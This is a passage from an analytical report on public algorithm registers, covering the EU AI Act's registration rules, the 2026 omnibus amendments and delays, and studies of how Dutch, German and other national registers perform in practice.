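| Make public authorities liable to fines everywhere (2022) | Article 99(8) leaves each member state to decide how far it fines them |
| Do not let providers argue their way out of the high-risk class (2023) | Article 6(3) lets them do so under listed conditions |
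| Do not require consultation for every deployment (2023) | Consultation is optional |
| Register foundation models (2023) | No registration; providers must document the models and publish a summary of the training content |
| Give people a right to complain (2023) | Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national authority |

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation, which Haataja and Bryson had also welcomed in Parliament's text. A person significantly affected by a deployer's decision can ask what part a high-risk system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were, information that a register entry cannot provide.

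The exemption in Article 6(3) is narrower than the one they criticised. It covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment. The Act's recitals give examples such as sorting and translating incoming documents. A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and, under Article 49(2), register the system in the database. Registration partly answers the 2023 objection, since outsiders can see who has claimed the exemption. But the three-month review is gone, so an authority that disagrees must act on its own initiative.

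Article 49(3) contains the duty that matters most for public bodies, and the 2023 article does not discuss it. Before using a high-risk system, a public authority must register itself, select the provider's entry and record its own use. According to section C of Annex VIII, it has to supply four things:

- its name and contact details, and those of anyone who submits the entry on its behalf
- a link to the provider's entry
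- a summary of the findings of its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights
- a summary of its data protection assessment, where it had to make one

A resident can therefore find out that the local welfare office uses a certain program, which would not have been possible under the 2021 proposal. The rights assessment could be the most useful part, because it has to cover who is affected, what could harm them and how staff oversee the system. Its usefulness to the public depends on how much of that an office puts in the summary. AlgorithmWatch had also asked for the context and geographical scope of each use, but the annex requires neither. Private deployers have no duty to register, so a company can use the same recruitment program as a city without appearing in the database.

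The provider's entry now includes the system's inputs and operating logic, which the 2021 proposal did not require. Article 71 requires the Commission to make the public part of the database free to consult, easy to navigate and machine-readable.

The Act is less open than the original proposal about policing, migration, asylum and border control. Article 49(4) puts high-risk systems in these areas, including biometric ones, in a secure section that only the Commission and the relevant national authorities can open. That section also holds less information, because providers leave out the description of inputs and logic, and deployers leave out both summaries. Cath and Jansen had criticised the first city registers for omitting law enforcement, and the public part of the EU database will omit it too. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, go into national registers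 instead.

### The omnibus amendments of 2026

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules applied, the European Commission proposed amending the Act through its *Digital Omnibus on AI*, part of an effort to simplify EU digital law. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Commission wanted to abolish registration for systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole, since without registration nobody outside a company would know that it had exempted itself.

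Parliament and the member states kept the registration duty, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported when they reached a deal. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it shortens the entries by deleting two items from section B of Annex VIII, the short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk (point 7) and the list of countries where the system was available (point 9).

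An entry will still show which condition of Article 6(3) the provider relies on, but not why that condition applies, although national authorities can request the full assessment. The entry also won't show whether the system is on sale in the reader's country. Public authorities have to register only their use of high-risk systems, so they don't have to record their use of an exempted one. The missing summary of reasons matters little for a program that sorts files, but it matters more when a provider has applied the exemption too broadly, because the summary would have let an outsider notice.

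The amendments also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of providers and deployers, set out in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. For Annex III systems, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had just published the first standard for high-risk systems.

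The postponement did not include registration, which is in section 5 of the same chapter, according to the contents list on the European Commission's *Article 71* page. The amendments do not change that section's date. The article that creates the database also kept its date of 2 August 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*. The omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before that date.

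The duty to register has formally applied since August 2026, but the rule that determines which systems are high-risk has not. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, a report for the news site Euractiv, wrote that companies might still have to register by 2 August. More plausibly, the duty has no practical effect until December 2027, because a provider cannot register a system as high-risk before the law classifies it as such, but the legislators did not state this in the text.

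Providers could not have registered in any case. Henning reported in July that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. On that timetable, it is not running in December 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed it. Article 26(8), which forbids public authorities from using unregistered high-risk systems, is among the provisions postponed to December 2027.

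The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare office that starts using a program in November 2027 could therefore leave it out of the database for almost three years.

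## What studies of working registers found, 2024 to 2026

The EU database is not running yet, so evidence on how registers work in practice comes from national and city registers. Researchers have examined which systems these registers list, what the entries disclose and whether people outside government can use them.

### Which systems get registered

Most governments do not require public bodies to disclose their algorithms. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries with a local researcher in each, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Only 18% of the countries required disclosure of government systems, the lowest share for any policy the index tracks. About 58% had a general policy on AI transparency, so many countries with such a policy did not require disclosure of the government's own systems.

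The 18% figure covers rules, which do not guarantee that registers are filled. Adams and colleagues name the Netherlands as a good example because its open-government law covers information about algorithms. Yet Esther Nieuwenhuizen of Utrecht University found in a 2024 article that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, according to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato's *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). That finding does not distinguish municipalities with nothing to register from those that had not started.

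The Dutch register grew from 1,034 published descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, according to statistics on the Algorithm Register's website, while the number of affiliated organisations rose from 471 to 513. Descriptions grew by 40% and organisations by only 9%, so most of the new entries probably came from organisations that had already joined. Growth slowed to about 22 descriptions a month in the first half of 2026, slightly less than the ministry needs to reach its target of 1,600 by the end of the year.

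A stricter test of coverage is to search the official register for systems that someone else has recorded. Dipto Das of Cornell University and Shion Guha of the University of Toronto did this as part of a wider study, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026). They compared several national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government technology projects. They searched for likely matches by title, organisation, web address, date and description, then checked each one by hand.

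| Country | Records in the national register | Records in Public Sector Tech Watch | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |

The Norwegian register contains about three-quarters of the systems that the European collection lists for Norway. The Dutch register is far larger but contains only nine of the 168 systems listed for the Netherlands, about 5%. Das and Guha warn that an unmatched system may still be in the register under another name or as part of a broader entry. The two sources also differ in scope, since about 41% of the records in the European collection are pilots, whereas 91% of those in the Dutch register are systems in operation. These differences could account for many of the missing matches, but there are still too few matches to treat the Dutch register as a full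 list.

Germany has no national register. Its closest substitute is the federal government's voluntary *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI opportunities", or MaKI), which opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in operation. By May 2026 it described 115 active systems and 205 more that agencies were planning or retiring, according to Peljto and colleagues. They found no entries from the federal criminal police or the federal police, the same kind of gap that Cath and Jansen had criticised in the first city registers. Their evidence that these two agencies have AI systems is weaker, because the press report they cite is about one German state's police.

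Agencies that take part still choose what to reveal. The Dutch markets regulator, the ACM, told the government website NL Digital Government that it registers its most important algorithms but describes some only in broad terms, because full details could undermine its oversight of companies. In Slovenia, the campaign group Danes je nov dan built its own registry of AI in public institutions rather than wait for officials. EDRi (2024), in *A new registry empowers the Slovenian public*, presented the registry as a response to official secrecy. Outsiders can list systems that an agency would prefer to leave out, but they cannot force it to supply details.

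### What the entries contain

In their main study, Das and Guha examined the register entries themselves. In June and July 2026 they searched for public lists of government AI in every country and collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The United States supplied 43% of the records. They also compared the schemas of fourteen national sources and two international collections.

Das and Guha left out registers run by a single city or agency, so Helsinki's and Kela's are missing, and Amsterdam's systems count only through the national register. This matters for the results because the Eurocities schema includes objection procedures, which Das and Guha found almost nowhere.

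Registers use different headings for similar information, so Das and Guha first reduced the headings to 23 common fields. For example, they merged "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" into one field on human involvement. Other fields cover purpose, data, procurement, legal basis, risk, outside evaluation and a public contact.

They then distinguished two reasons why a reader might find nothing on a subject. A structural omission occurs when the register's schema has no field for that subject. A reporting omission occurs when the field exists but the agency leaves it empty, as Amsterdam did with the impact assessment in its holiday-rental entry. Whoever runs the register must correct a structural omission, while correcting a reporting omission is up to the agency that wrote the entry.

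The structural omissions mostly concern the information a person would need to challenge a system:

| Field | Schemas with the field, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| System name | 16 |
| Responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage of the system's life | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
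| How to appeal | 1 (US) |

Das and Guha's count for risks is probably too low, because it leaves out the UK, whose ATRS template has a section on risks. They may have coded only the summary information that is easy to download, which would also explain why the British records came out as almost 100% complete. The general pattern is still plausible, because these fields would be rare even if one or two more schemas included them.

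Reporting omissions are also common, especially in ambitious registers. The US inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, the most of any source, but agencies filled in each field for an average of only 54.9% of records. The fields they often left blank include the one on appeals, which no other schema has. Argentina's register is 100% complete but has only five fields. A government can therefore score well on completion by requiring little information, or on number of fields by including ones that agencies leave blank.

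Das and Guha also tested whether schemas are becoming more alike. They scored each pair by dividing the number of fields the two share by the number that appear in either. For example, two schemas with ten fields each, six of them shared, have 14 different fields in total and score 0.43. The scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85 and averaged 0.53. If governments were copying their contemporaries, schemas adopted around the same time should be the most alike. Pairs adopted within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and the rest averaged 0.504. When Das and Guha shuffled the adoption dates at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. They found no clear grouping by region either.

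As a result, readers still cannot easily compare entries across borders, the problem Eurocities had tried to solve for cities. Governments may nevertheless have drawn on each other's work, since a government can borrow the idea of a register and write its own fields.

For the German audit, Peljto and colleagues turned the requirements of a 2025 proposal for a national register into checklists. The researcher Lorenz wrote the proposal, and AlgorithmWatch published it. Peljto's team then compared the checklists with what any visitor could see on MaKI and on *Plattform Lernende Systeme*, a showcase of 1,305 AI projects in Germany. They marked each item "yes", "no" or "partially", or "no access" if an outsider could not check it.

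Both platforms did reasonably well on basic descriptions. MaKI has fields for data protection assessments, but agencies left them blank, without explanation, for every system the auditors analysed. It gives risk classifications for some systems but not the assessments behind them, and the showcase has no risk information. Neither platform lets readers comment on individual entries.

The showcase's poor result means little, because its purpose is to promote research and industry, not to hold government to account. The audit's charts also need careful reading, because every item has the same weight. Peljto and colleagues acknowledge that a missing agency logo counts as much against MaKI as a missing discussion of the effects on fundamental rights.

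The Dutch register has a field for such assessments, but Nieuwenhuizen found one in only 5% of entries. According to Peljto and colleagues, the Dutch schema has one general data field, which mixes training data with the data a system processes in daily use. The Eurocities schema separates the two and has an optional field on bias, but cities fill in all of these as free text, and nobody enforces the fields marked as required.

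### Who uses the entries

Watchdogs consult registers. Chandni Bagchi used the Dutch register and other public documents to study how the ten largest Dutch municipalities apply data protection law to their algorithms. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom published the study as *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025).

Watchdogs, however, have a low opinion of the entries. Nieuwenhuizen studied five registers and interviewed 20 people: six managers in public bodies, seven staff of oversight authorities and seven members of watchdog groups. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (2023), by Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, presented the interim results. Interviewees complained that registers had no clear goal, no defined audience and little oversight. One recalled that registers were originally meant to let citizens verify that an algorithm did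 not discriminate unlawfully. The aim had since become "more transparency", which was too vague for anyone to judge whether an entry met it. Others spoke of sham transparency, and of organisations that wanted a register but did not provide the time or money to keep it current.

In the published article, oversight authorities and civil society groups found the information of limited use. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors similarly concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform.

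The same research found a benefit inside government. To complete an entry, civil servants had to consider whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called this a "disciplining effect" and described registration as a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". This finding gives some support to Floridi's argument that registers improve officials' conduct even if nobody checks them, although answering the questions may matter more than expecting someone to read the answers. Interviews can show that officials reflected on a system, but they can't establish whether it improved as a result.

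Martijn van Vliet, who worked for the Dutch police, studied how six public organisations registered their algorithms. They listed the algorithms, classified the risks, gathered the documents internally, reviewed and rewrote them for readers, published the entry and maintained it. Some organisations treated the register as only the end of this process, and others as a way to govern their use of AI. They also differed in how much attention they gave to maintenance, which Haataja and Bryson had expected to be among the hardest parts.

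Saidot now describes its product in terms of internal management. NordTalks, in an undated profile of Haataja, calls it an "AI governance and risk management platform" that Amsterdam and Helsinki use to run their registers. A limited search found no talks, interviews or articles by Haataja since mid-2023 on upkeep, purchased systems, generative AI or the use of registers as internal tools. Her views on the Dutch findings are therefore unknown, but the findings fit her 2022 advice that organisations keep systematic records of all their systems.

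Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, which she defended in September 2025, links this internal benefit to public trust. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* summarises its four sub-studies, which included survey experiments. Transparency can raise trust directly, by explaining why an algorithm produced a result, or indirectly, because organisations that must disclose their algorithms often improve how they use them. The thesis also concludes that different audiences need different information.

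Registers are better suited to the indirect route because their entries seldom explain individual results. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) notes a similar finding from an earlier experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen, in which explaining an algorithm's decisions increased citizens' trust more than making the algorithm accessible to outside experts.

Trusting and understanding a system does not give people influence over it. Aula and Erkkilä argue that debates about algorithmic transparency often expose problems without creating institutions through which civil society could control how governments use AI. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) define transparency as meaningful when it relates to people's own experience, when an organisation can produce it, and when it opens a way to act, such as appealing a decision or discovering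 that others have received the same unfair treatment. By this standard, an accurate register entry is incomplete if it offers no route to an appeal, and nearly all the schemas that Das and Guha compared lack such a route.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial in a Dutch city that tested how useful a register entry was to people who help citizens with complaints. The researchers chose the entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. Four municipal staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations took part. The researchers drew a map of the system, mainly from the register entry, and in three-hour workshops six of the eight participants marked what was missing or unclear.

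The civil society staff added complaint routes missing from the entry, including the data protection authority, the ombudsman and the civil courts. They also questioned its statements that the city had assessed data protection and fundamental rights. The entry did not show who had taken part in the assessments, what they had found or which version of the software they had examined. Municipal staff added the aldermen and the city council, who oversee the system. The ombudsman's staff added least. They wanted to know how a decision affects the citizen, and one of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

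De Troya and colleagues used the maps in a safety analysis, a method that engineers developed for industries such as aviation. The analyst names a loss to prevent, maps who controls what and what information they get back, and looks for actions that could lead to the loss. In one hypothetical case, Avola draws on out-of-date records and wrongly advises against a benefit. The caseworker trusts the program and agrees. The citizen complains, but staff treat the complaint as a single case, so nobody notices that others have had the same problem or asks the supplier to correct the program. The entry shows none of this and presents the caseworker's final say as a safeguard.

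The exercise had only a few participants and needed experts to run it, so a city could hardly repeat it for every entry. It also depended on the municipality's willingness to share the full rights assessment. The researchers found no evidence of a rights violation in that assessment. Where the form asked how the city measured Avola's errors, staff had written that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. An ombudsman who obtained the assessment through a freedom-of-information request would still have had no error rate to use in a complaint or court case.
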